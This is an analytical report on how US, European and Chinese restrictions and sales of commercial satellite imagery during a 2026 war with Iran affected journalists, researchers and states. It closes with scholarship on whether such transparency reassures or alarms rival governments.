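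Todd Harrison, the defence analyst who had discussed the Gaza restrictions in 2023, made the best case for worrying anyway. He told BBC Verify, in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*, that Iran had little satellite surveillance of its own and depended on Russia, China and whatever it could get from commercial providers. American and European firms have some of the best satellites in the world, so their pictures would be enormously valuable to Iran. Evan Hill, a Washington Post reporter who examined pictures that Iran released, thought its targeting was already "quite good". The two views are compatible if Iran's foreign suppliers were generous, but then American pictures would have added less than Harrison suggests.

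### Would two weeks have been enough?

Few of the critics objected to every delay. Lair agreed that nobody should want adversaries to use commercial pictures for targeting, but he objected to the indefinite hold in April. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. "I'm not sure that the indefinite hold does." He guessed that the real reason was embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed, such as dead schoolgirls and dead American service members. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite venture Common Space, also suspected that the government wanted to restrict the public's view of the war.

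Lair's point is strongest for things that move, such as ships and soldiers, but an old picture can still help an attacker hit a target that stays put. On 27 March an Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia reportedly damaged an American E-3 radar plane and several refuelling aircraft. Planet's 14-day delay was in force, so the newest picture of the base available to ordinary customers was from about 13 March. Iran may have had newer pictures from another source, or it may have used an older one, since large aircraft tend to park in the same few places.

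A longer hold might also have kept Iran from learning how well its attacks had gone. If a missile lands 40 metres short of a radar, the attacker can use a picture of the crater to correct its aim, even two weeks later if the radar is still standing. This is a better argument for the April policy than any that Planet gave in its notices, but Iran evidently did not need Planet's pictures to see what it had hit. It published its own satellite pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes, and a Washington Post comparison suggested that they were genuine.

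The area the hold covered is harder to justify than its length. Images of American bases in Kuwait could help Iran attack them, but images of Minab would be of little use in planning an attack, since Iranian officials can visit the school themselves. Including Gaza and southern Lebanon is a little easier to explain, because Israeli troops were operating in both and Planet's stated aim was to protect allies as well as Americans. The hold also covered Edwards Air Force Base in California, which is well out of range of Iran's missiles. Officials may have wanted to protect other secrets there, since the base is a centre for testing new aircraft.

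None of this proves that the motive was to avoid embarrassment, and the timing of the first hold counts somewhat against it. Planet's notice of 6 March did not name Iran, and the Minab story was on front pages mostly in the days after it. A government trying to suppress that story would have started with Iran. The suspicion is more reasonable for the later step, because by 4 April the story was well established and the hold covered the whole country. Marshall's explanation fits both theories, since limiting publication while keeping core customers supplied is a sensible way to keep pictures from either Iran or American voters.

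The officials who made the request could have answered some of these doubts by explaining it. They did not issue a formal shutter-control order, which under the rules should cover only the smallest area and shortest period necessary. General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, seemed to doubt that restrictions would achieve much in the long run. On 1 April, three days before Planet's third notice, he said that military leaders could try telling companies what to do, but that the growing difficulty of hiding operations was "just the way it is". He wanted war games to include an enemy who uses commercial imagery.

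### What investigators lost

Some of the damage to journalism was only delay. Carlos Gonzalez, the head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that even a two-week wait meant qualifying findings more carefully until a picture could confirm them. Benjamin Strick, who had analysed the Bucha pictures, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because people are still arguing about what happened. A government that gives a false account may not be much troubled by a correction weeks later.

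The Washington Post was still able to count damage at American bases without recent Planet images, but it had to start from images released by Iran, one of the warring governments. Its reporters found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Hill said that with Planet's images they could have been more precise and fully confident that the images were legitimate.

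Several reporters also told CJR about stories they would have pursued if they had had the imagery, on weapons, the positions of forces, and damage to American equipment that nobody had fully reported. Logan Williams of Bellingcat said that Planet's frequent coverage had let his team follow moving targets, such as ships that smuggle stolen grain and falsify their reported positions. An occasional picture from another company is a poor substitute, because the ship will have moved on.

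The restrictions hindered reporting, aid planning and research on Gaza that had nothing to do with American bases. Israel does not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently, so BBC Verify relies on satellite pictures to report on damage there. BBC Verify said earlier delays had never gone this far. Oxfam had used pictures to plan what equipment to bring in. Ballinger's tool, first developed in 2023, combines free European pictures with sharp American ones to track destruction there. Without the sharp pictures, researchers struggle to tell what kind of building was destroyed or what weapon destroyed it.

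Ballinger's video also lists monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work the hold disrupted. Iran had been keeping IAEA inspectors out of its bombed sites, so commercial images were among the few ways for anyone without a spy satellite to see whether it was digging at Isfahan or Pickaxe Mountain. The hold removed much of that evidence during a war that was partly about those sites. Governments among Planet's core customers could presumably still see the images, but other governments had to rely on what someone else told them or buy images elsewhere.

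Planet's satellites kept photographing the region, so some of these stories may only be delayed. If the company opens its archive, researchers will be able to study images from the spring of 2026, as they once did with old pictures of Fordow. Until then, as CJR observed, people may not know what they missed.

### Congress asks for a plan

In July, members of Congress moved to make such restrictions compulsory. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved an intelligence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. According to the committee's own summary, the bill would "enforce restrictions" on imaging companies under government contract, barring them from giving the public "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". Abdel-Ghani reports that the committee also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draft a plan for regulating these companies.

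Payload concluded that the bill would end the companies' ability to regulate themselves. Because the restrictions attach to contracts, they could presumably apply to satellites exempt from shutter control under the 2020 licensing rule. The National Reconnaissance Office had tried to do much the same with its draft contract clause. A company could avoid the restrictions by giving up its government business, but BlackSky or Planet would lose a large part of its income.

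The industry reacted mildly. Vantor said it was reviewing the bill, and ICEYE hoped that the director of national intelligence would give companies "a seat at the table" in designing the oversight. The bill also encourages agencies to use more commercial imagery, so companies that accept the restrictions may sell more.

Newspapers could read a law and challenge it in court, an advantage over the quiet requests of 2026. The law's effect would depend largely on how it defined "sensitive". The committee's summary mentions no time limit and no exception for pictures of public interest, and an official could argue that the Port Shuaiba pictures were sensitive. The bill would also not restrict foreign companies. Kevin O'Connell, an American space-policy expert quoted by NEWSru.co.il, said that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same places.

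## Whether foreign suppliers keep the evidence available

O'Connell's remark reflects a common view of the industry, that no government can suppress pictures of a place once companies in many countries sell them. The American licensing rule of 2020 rests on much the same reasoning. In *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*, Jassem quotes the aerospace analyst Adrian Norris, who predicts that in five years nobody will have complete control over commercial satellite imagery. Norris says the United States had that control twenty years ago and shared it with Europe ten years ago.

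During the war with Iran, buyers who lost access to American satellite images found others, though many were coarser or came later. But within two months of Planet's indefinite hold, American officials were asking a foreign supplier to delay its images too.

### Who filled the gap

Energy traders, insurers and shipping firms needed new suppliers as much as newspapers did, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. Iran had blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Kuva Space, a Finnish company with hyperspectral satellites, said that by 29 March as many as 97% of the ships still passing through had switched off their tracking beacons. Anyone trying to locate the tankers had to use overhead imagery, and Kuva began getting inquiries from American news organisations.

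Airbus was the closest replacement for Vantor because its images are about as sharp. It charges a few hundred dollars per image, according to CJR, and *New Lines Magazine* bought some for an investigation of Israeli air strikes on oil depots in Tehran. Other journalists used resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Airbus said it complied with sanctions and export controls but would not otherwise discuss its policy on images of the region, so reporters could not know how long it would keep selling them.

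Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, gives away the data from its Sentinel-2 satellites and its Sentinel-1 radar satellites. The New York Times used Copernicus to show how many towns Israel had destroyed in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used it to find a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Bellingcat had a tool that used Sentinel-1 data to map probable damage. These are all large things. Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels easily show a tanker 300 metres long, but they probably would not have shown the hole in the roof at Minab.

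Nobody replaced Planet's daily survey. Airbus's sharpest satellites mostly photograph places that customers request, so a journalist has to suspect that something happened at a place before ordering a picture of it. SatNews (2026) reported that when Planet began reopening its archive in July, the pictures of the Isfahan and Bushehr areas showed collapsed drone factories and new fortifications at underground sites. Foreign satellites may have photographed the same places in the spring, but the public could see those pictures only if somebody bought and published them.

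### Counting the damage with Iran's own pictures

The Washington Post's count of damage at American bases is the best evidence that researchers can manage without new American pictures. The Post explained its method in an investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). Since the start of the war, Iranian state-affiliated news agencies had been posting sharp satellite pictures that supposedly showed successful strikes. The reporters checked that 128 of these showed the places named in their captions. They compared them with Sentinel-2 images in several colour bands and, where available, with Planet's pictures, generally those up to 8 March.

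The comparison confirmed 109 of the pictures and was inconclusive for the other 19, which the Post left out. The reporters found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the pictures. They also searched Planet's pictures and found ten damaged structures that Iran's did not show. These brought the total up to 14 April to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. Two outside analysts checked the work.

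Sentinel-2 images can confirm only fairly large damage. A burnt hangar 60 metres long and 40 metres wide covers 24 pixels, while a small radar dome might fill one. Some of the 19 excluded pictures were therefore probably genuine. Where the Post lacked a sharp picture of its own, it also counted only one structure, even if Iran's picture seemed to show several. Excluding pictures and counting this way both lower the total, so the true number is probably higher. A forger could have added details too small to check against Sentinel-2 images, but Iran had less reason to do this because it had plenty of real damage to show.

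The pictures are less useful for judging how accurately Iran fired, because Iran chose which ones to publish and had little reason to include a crater in empty desert. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS who reviewed them for the Post, called the attacks precise because he saw "no random craters indicating misses". His inference is safer for any base that Iran showed in full, since near misses would be visible there.

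The American military disputed that the damage was extensive but gave no specifics. The foreign sources kept the evidence available in this case, but the Post did not publish until 6 May, whereas news organisations had needed a day or two in the first week of the war. The method also depended on one of the warring governments wanting people to see the damage, so it would not work for a site that both sides preferred to keep quiet about.

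### Chinese suppliers

Washington has much less influence over Chinese companies. Before the war, MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, used AI to identify American aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar and published their numbers and types, according to another Post article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026).

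MizarVision does not disclose where its pictures come from. Some appear to be from Vantor and Airbus. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities, and Planet said it had verified that MizarVision's wartime pictures did not come from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, understood that MizarVision was buying a lot of imagery from China's Jilin satellites.

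The source matters because two firms selling the same company's pictures amount to one supplier. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, wrote that Airbus satellites were the most plausible source of pictures MizarVision had published of an American base. *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes how the committee tracked four Airbus satellites for 48 hours, looking for moments when one was in range, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. This test shows that Airbus could have taken the pictures. The much larger Jilin fleet probably had chances in the same 48 hours, so the case against Airbus is weak without more evidence. If Moolenaar is right, though, anyone who checked MizarVision's pictures against Airbus's was comparing pictures from the same company.

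Chinese firms also have to consider their own government's interests. MizarVision holds a certificate that companies need to supply the Chinese military, so it is unlikely to publish labelled pictures of the silos at Yumen and would be a poor source on Chinese bases. Those interests are also much of the reason it is a good source on American bases.

Iran may not have needed to rely on what these firms published. The Financial Times, citing leaked Iranian military documents, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards secretly acquired a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in late 2024 (Prothom Alo, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*). The satellite reportedly photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March, and on the 14th Donald Trump confirmed that American planes there had been hit (Geo News, *China dismisses claims of aiding Iran with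 satellite intelligence on US bases*). Beijing denied the story and Reuters could not verify it. If the report is true, Iran was photographing the base itself in the same week that Planet's 14-day delay kept pictures of it from newspapers.

The United States gave a different reason for each of the three Chinese firms it sanctioned on 8 May. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses The Earth Eye, the company behind TEE-01B, of providing imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases at Iran's request. The only reason it gives for sanctioning MizarVision is that the firm "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity", which American newspapers had also done.

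China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* predicted that the sanctions would have little effect. Chang Guang had been under American sanctions since December 2023 and, according to the State Department itself, still went on to help Iran, which supports this prediction. Such sanctions generally bar Americans from doing business with the firms, so they may be a bigger obstacle for an American newspaper than for Iran. A legal exemption for informational materials might let the newspaper buy an archived picture, but probably not order a new one.

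The most serious American claim came in September and concerned an Iranian strike on 17 July, which hit sleeping quarters at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding four. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese entities had supplied Iran with sharp images of the base from before and after the attack, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026). American officials told the Journal that this was the strongest evidence yet that Chinese support had led to American deaths, but they did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Chinese officials rejected the claim and asked for evidence.

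The officials may well be right that Iran had the pictures. It is harder to show that the strike depended on them, since barracks do not move and an older picture might have been enough. William Goodhind, one of the analysts who checked the Post's count, had already concluded in May that Iran was deliberately hitting accommodation at several bases. Still, if the claim is true, Iran was getting sharp pictures ten weeks after the sanctions, when many journalists and researchers could not get them. Having many sellers in the market may keep images available to a determined government but not to a newspaper.

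### Washington asks the European Union

Antoine Rostand, president of the French analysis firm Kayrros, told SpaceNews in May that Copernicus had "kept operating with no restrictions". On 26 May, American officials asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to delay the release of some Copernicus images. A committee of member-state representatives supported the request on 10 June, and the Council, where the member governments take decisions, approved it on 13 July.

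The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) withholds Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours after collection. Its stated purpose is to stop other states or armed groups from using the data to threaten the EU, its members or their allies. The Council gave no evidence that anyone had done so. It acted under a treaty article that normally requires unanimity, so a single member government could probably have blocked the delay.

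The area is smaller than some reports suggested. Al Arabiya English's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* described it as the Gulf region where strikes were occurring. The five corner points in the decision's annex enclose about 105,000 square kilometres of open sea, roughly the area of Iceland. The nearest corner is about 400 km from the Strait of Hormuz. The delay therefore did not stop anyone from using Sentinel-2 to check damage at bases in Kuwait or Bahrain, as the Post had done.

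The delay was most likely meant to protect warships, since the United States was blockading Iran by sea. An aircraft carrier is about 330 metres long, or 33 pixels in a Sentinel-2 picture. At 30 knots it can travel more than 1,300 km in 24 hours, so a day-old picture is nearly useless for finding it. A 24-hour delay over open water is much better suited to protecting ships than an indefinite hold on pictures of a whole country.

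The 24-hour delay affects people who follow ships or oil spills as they happen. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 data reached users in less than three hours on average, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. People could still track ships outside the zone. *Eye in the sky* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that in October a Sentinel-2 image showed 19 simultaneous transfers of oil or other energy cargo near the Omani port of Sohar, about 300 km to the west.

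The European procedure took seven weeks and produced a public document showing who asked for the delay, where it applies and how long each image is held back. Nobody has published as much about the American request to Planet. Europe's decision has no end date, however, and the European Commission, which runs Copernicus, said only that the delay would last as long as necessary.

The EU had been less open the year before. In April 2025 Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reported that Sentinel-2 pictures of the Red Sea were appearing on public websites 24 to 48 hours late. Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund, matched several of the delays to days when the EU's naval mission announced that it had escorted a merchant ship. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships there, and the US government had accused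 Chang Guang of supplying them with pictures, which the company denied. The European Commission said only that access depended on "applicable regulations and operational considerations".

Protecting the convoys is the most plausible explanation for those gaps. If so, the EU was already willing to delay releasing images for its own reasons. Two suppliers with ships in the same waters may withhold images at the same time even if nobody asks them to.

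### How a shared request changes the odds

Suppose four companies sell equally good pictures of an air base, and each has a 50% chance of withholding them. If they decide independently, the chance that all four withhold is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a buyer will find at least one still selling 94% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of the time a government makes a request that all four obey, and that otherwise they decide as before. The chance that at least one is still selling falls to:

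0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.66

Most of this fall comes from the companies withholding at the same times. A small part comes from each company withholding more often than before, 65% of the time overall instead of half. If they still withheld at the same times but each did so only half the time overall, the chance would be about 70%.

The table uses the same figures to show what happens when more companies enter the market.

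| Suppliers | Chance that at least one still sells |
|---|---|
| Four, deciding independently | 94% |
| Four, all of which obey the shared request | 66% |
| Ten, all of which obey the shared request | 70% |
| Four that obey it, plus one that does not | 83% |

Going from four companies to ten hardly helps if they all answer to the same government, because the chance that the evidence stays available can never rise above 70%. Adding one company outside that government's influence helps far more.

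Nobody knows the real probabilities, but in the spring of 2026 the American firms behaved much like a single supplier. Even Satellogic, which had not answered CJR's questions, put Iran on a list of areas with limits on general commercial sales, according to SpaceNews. The EU joined the restrictions only for one patch of sea, and the Chinese firms did not join them at all. Beijing could presumably stop Chinese firms from selling pictures of a Chinese base while American firms kept selling them. Counting governments, separately for each place, is therefore a better measure of how secure the supply is than counting companies. Even that count will be too optimistic if the only pictures left are too coarse for the question, as pictures with 10-metre pixels would be for finding a hole in a roof.

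### Satellites of their own

A government that doesn't trust any seller can buy its own satellites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) surveys how far governments around the Gulf have got. The United Arab Emirates is furthest ahead, with five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimetres and have been fully operational since 9 June 2026. Saudi Arabia has much less, but on 7 August it signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. Pakistan launched five between January 2025 and April 2026.

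The war can't have caused most of these purchases. The first of the Emirati satellites went up in August 2024, and Pakistan's launches began more than a year before the fighting. Kelevitch reads the Saudi pact partly as a response to losing American pictures, but concedes that the announcement emphasized troops, nuclear weapons and money. The choice of partners also looks political, because the Emirates were next door and had better satellites.

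Kelevitch mainly argues that these states have exchanged one dependence for another. ICEYE, the Finnish radar company, helped build the Emirati satellites. European companies built Göktürk-1, Turkey's sharpest optical satellite, and China launched all of Pakistan's. Kelevitch is partly right. The owner of a satellite already in orbit no longer needs the builder's approval, but small radar satellites tend to last only a few years, so the builder regains leverage each time one needs replacing.

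Kelevitch also cites the EU's delay over the Gulf of Oman as a warning about relying on ICEYE, a Finnish company. That goes too far, because the Council delayed data from the EU's own satellites and gave ICEYE no instructions.

National satellites may provide little evidence to people outside government, because a state that owns a satellite can withhold all of its images, as the superpowers did for most of the Cold War. During the war with Iran, Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks, according to CJR. Those governments are unlikely to publish satellite images of their own damaged bases. Free imagery may also become scarcer, because the Trump administration has cut off funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial companies could take it over.

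Common Space, a non-profit co-founded by Bill Greer, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid organisations. Greer hopes to avoid depending on government money. The venture still has to raise capital, find a way to keep out dangerous customers and choose a base outside American control. Choosing the base may be the hardest part. Wherever it is, some government would have to authorise the satellite and could then interfere with it. A small country with no troops in the region would have less reason of its own to hide pictures, but it might find an American request hard to refuse.

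According to the figures in the table, one satellite that a shared request would not cover would do more to keep pictures available than six more American companies. It could not replace Planet's daily survey, however, and might get a good view of any one place only every few days.

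## When visibility reassures rival states and when it alarms them

A government that buys clear, recent pictures of its rival's bases may not feel any safer. Scholars were already debating whether such pictures reassure states before the first high-resolution commercial imaging satellite reached orbit, and most of their arguments still apply.

### The case for reassurance

Governments that can't see what a rival is doing often prepare for the worst. *The Perils of Global Transparency* (Lindley 2007) describes the conventional wisdom that transparency usually reduces such unwarranted fears. If a government looks at its neighbour's border every day and finds the tanks still in their depots, it has less reason to call up its own reserves, which gives the neighbour less to worry about.

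Being watched may restrain a rival state, because an attack that depends on surprise is less attractive if the victim can see it coming. Dehqanzada and Florini (2000) set out this argument in *Secrets for Sale*, a Carnegie Endowment study, and accept that it is often, though not always, right.

Commercial pictures should help most where a state has no satellites of its own. Florini (1988), in *The opening skies*, noted that the superpowers had long been used to photographing each other, but that satellites owned by other governments and by companies, whose pictures anyone could buy, were new. Those pictures had already revealed new information about Soviet military facilities on the Kola peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. In August 1987 West German intelligence used SPOT pictures to publicise a chemical weapons plant that Libya was building near Rabta. A small state that relies on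 an ally's spy satellites sees only what the ally chooses to show it, and it can use commercial pictures to check that information.

A peaceful appearance proves little by itself, since a government planning an attack will try to look peaceful too. *Costly Concealment* (2022) uses a formal model to argue that such an appearance can be credible evidence, because keeping up a cooperative front while secretly planning something else is a burden for a hostile government. Satellites should add to that burden. Iran had to disguise an entrance and an electrical substation at Natanz, which a country with nothing to hide would not have bothered to do. The argument is weaker for anything that fits in an ordinary workshop, because it is easy to hide.

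*What you don't know can hurt you*, a statistical study of conflicts between 1982 and 1999, argues that governments more open to foreign media are less likely to start conflicts. But the political scientist Kristin Lord points out in *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?* that openness may be a result of peace, and warns that governments could become secretive again if the world became more dangerous. Governments also choose whether to admit foreign reporters, whereas satellite companies photograph a country without its government's permission. Even if open governments are more peaceful, photographing a closed country may not make its government less likely to start a conflict.

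### How seeing more can make things worse

Even accurate imagery can make conflict more likely. Dehqanzada and Florini point out that uncertainty about a rival's strength can keep the peace. A government that thinks its neighbour may have anywhere from 50 to 200 working aircraft might leave it alone, but could decide to attack if images clearly showed only 50.

Not every attacker needs surprise. Russia invaded Ukraine even though satellites had observed its build-up around the country extremely well. Payload's *Deterrence By Observation*, an article sponsored by Planet, uses that build-up as its main example in making the company's case for transparency.

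Lord adds that some wars come from conflicting goals, and that seeing the conflict more clearly may make it worse. A government that learns that its neighbour wants its territory will rightly be alarmed. That isn't a failure of transparency, since the government may now have time to prepare or find allies.

Alarm is harder to defend when it rests on a misread image. A few weeks after the Chernobyl accident, American television networks cited SPOT pictures of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk as evidence that Moscow had decided to resume nuclear testing, but the pictures showed routine activity. In 1992 a newspaper called the *European* published a picture of an Algerian military airbase, printed upside down and backwards, and identified it as a "nuclear research complex". In May 1998 *Newsweek* marked a hole in a picture as the place where it said India had just exploded a nuclear device,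 but the picture was more than five years old and the hole was an animal pen.

Dehqanzada and Florini, who collected these mistakes, thought none had yet done grave damage. Analysts outside government have since become much more experienced, and they check each other's work, but a correction may still come too late if two armies are already on alert.

In a 1999 article, Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord tested the view that transparency reassures rival states by studying seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord found that transparency often made the crisis worse. Its effect in the case of the First World War was unclear, and in one case a lack of transparency seemed to have helped ease tensions.

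Their account of the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt shows how this can happen. Israel had a free press and open political arguments, so President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt could draw on many reports. Some emphasised belligerent statements by Israeli leaders, and others described a country divided over how to respond. Nasser had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed, and he concluded that he could safely draw out the crisis for political gain.

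In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, Britain and France nearly fought over territory on the upper Nile. Newspapers in both countries played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. The leaders avoided war partly by negotiating in secret, and only because France accepted a humiliating defeat. Publicity makes it harder for a leader to back down, since voters and opponents can see the concession.

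These crises are better evidence about the effects of newspapers and parliaments than about those of satellites. A picture of an airfield contains fewer contradictory messages than a week of Israeli political debate, so governments are more likely to repeat Nasser's mistake with the commentary on a picture than with the picture itself. Finel and Lord studied disputes that had already become crises, so they would have missed any that openness settled early. They still thought transparency was probably good on balance.

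The lesson about backing down applies more directly to satellites. In October 1962 President Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, and had six days to consider his response before he told the public. Part of the settlement, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, stayed secret for years. If a newspaper could have bought the same pictures, Kennedy might have had to respond within hours, with Congress and the public already demanding an attack.

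### Pictures and public opinion

*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) reports survey experiments on how commercial satellite images affect support for leaders and their foreign policies. The experiments gave randomly chosen groups different information and compared their answers. The images shifted people's opinions and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government.

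After meeting Kim Jong Un in 2018, Donald Trump said that everybody could feel safer and that there was no longer a nuclear threat from North Korea. Within months, researchers published commercial satellite images of undeclared North Korean missile bases. A leader has more trouble calming the public when independent images contradict him. If the images had supported Trump, he would have had better evidence than his own word, and perhaps more freedom to make a deal.

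The experiments measured what citizens think of their own government's policies, not whether a rival government feels safer. Officials have secret intelligence and years of experience with the other side, so one picture should sway them less than it sways a survey respondent. Imagery can still affect officials indirectly, through public opinion. The same two scholars warned in a Good Authority article about China's missile silos that commercial imagery could push leaders toward more confrontational policies if it mobilised the public.

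Müller found a similar imbalance in his study of the Chinese silos and the war in Ukraine. The satellite images influenced debate in the United States and internationally, but China and Russia did not change course. In both cases, publicity did more to alarm the countries watching than to restrain China or Russia.

If a government publishes proof that one country is breaking an agreement, states outside the dispute may decide that they would be foolish to keep to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) refers to research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this "disclosure dilemma".

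### Why a state may refuse monitoring

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to limit their weapons. Inspections could address the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree. But Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors learn other things too, such as where a base's defences are weak. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack.

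In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of losing the benefits of the deal × value of those benefits ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

As a hypothetical example, suppose the two states have 100 units of value to divide. A war would destroy 20 units, leaving the watcher with 50 and the other state with 30. A new weapon would raise the other state's result in a war from 30 to 80. Each month of secret work on the weapon uses up 1 unit of that state's value and has a 10% chance of success, so a month of cheating has an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units.

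The most the watcher can offer for good behaviour is the 20 units that a war would destroy. The cheater loses them if the weapon is finished, which the model assumes everyone would notice, or if the watcher discovers the work first. If *d* is the monthly chance of discovering unfinished work, and a month's delay makes no difference to what a payoff is worth, cheating does not pay when:

(0.1 + 0.9 × *d*) × 20 ≥ 4

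The watcher needs about an 11% chance of discovering the work each month. If the work had a 20% chance of success each month, the watcher would need about 31%. Large structures that take years to build, such as missile silos, should therefore be easier to limit than weapons a state can make quickly in a small building.

The monitored state also has to be safe from attack. It could throw the inspectors out and start arming openly, which in this example would be worth about 34 units to it. Any deal must give it at least that much, leaving at most 66 for the watcher. Before any inspections, a war is worth 50 to the watcher. If the inspectors learn enough to raise the value of war above 66, the watcher would do better by attacking than by accepting the best deal available. The monitored state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

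Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms talks between the world wars. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them, and the great powers limited them by treaty without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to check, because a factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscripts could quickly fill out an army. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. That discovery could have encouraged an enemy and made France doubt that Britain could honour its promise to help defend it.

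Iraq's refusal did far more harm. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

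Coe and Vaynman reject the view, held by many writers, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons of mass destruction. They rely on a study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this view and a good deal against it. Recordings of Saddam's meetings also support their position, since officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without revealing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides agreed to narrower inspections in the treaty they signed in 1987. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical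 details of the permitted ones.

The arms races in these case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspections may not have caused all of that spending, since some of these governments might have kept arming even with perfect inspections because they wanted to win.

Commercial satellites change the problem because the companies that operate them do not ask the monitored state's permission. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make agreements easier, and credit spy satellites with the success of SALT I after similar talks had failed in 1964. Commercial images could also make agreements easier for states that have no spy satellites. They reduce what a state gains by refusing inspectors, because letting a rival count the aircraft at an airfield reveals little more if anyone can already buy a picture of it.

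Commercial satellite images expose a state's airfields even if it gets no agreement in return. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why this matters between India and Pakistan. Neither may have liked being photographed by American and Soviet satellites, but each could tolerate it as long as nobody passed the pictures to the other, whereas a company will sell to both. The photographed state also doesn't know who ordered the pictures, so it can't tell whether the buyer is checking compliance with a treaty or planning an attack.

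A state exposed by commercial satellite imagery may respond by hiding more. Dehqanzada and Florini predicted that the imagery would lead governments to invest in concealment, deception and anti-satellite weapons, and that this could harm confidence-building between vulnerable rivals. For example, a government that moves its missiles into tunnels to protect them from attack also makes it harder for its neighbours to see that it has only a few.

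Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a third party that inspects everything but reveals only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies. An imagery company instead sells the full image and leaves the buyer to interpret it, so even an impartial company could help an attacker. The International Atomic Energy Agency is closer to the third party they describe, since it keeps most of what its inspectors see confidential.

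### Have commercial pictures calmed a dispute?

There seem to be few clearly documented cases in which commercial satellite images calmed a dispute between states. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because a government that buys images of its neighbour, sees nothing worrying and drops the subject has no reason to announce it, whereas images of a new missile field are widely reported.

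The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 came close to testing whether commercial satellite imagery could reassure states. In September 1990 American officials said that a large Iraqi army in Kuwait was threatening Saudi Arabia. The *St. Petersburg Times*, a Florida newspaper, bought Soviet commercial satellite pictures taken that month, and the analysts it consulted saw little sign of such a force. The newspaper published the story in January 1991, shortly before the American-led bombing began, and it had no obvious effect. By then the dispute was about getting Iraq out of Kuwait, so reassurance about Saudi Arabia would not have settled it. The pictures also could not rule out well-hidden troops.

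Pakistan carried out its own air strikes on 27 February 2019, the day after India's attack on Balakot and before anyone had published a sharp picture of the site. If Pakistan's public had seen at once that the buildings were still standing, its government might have found it easier to hold back.
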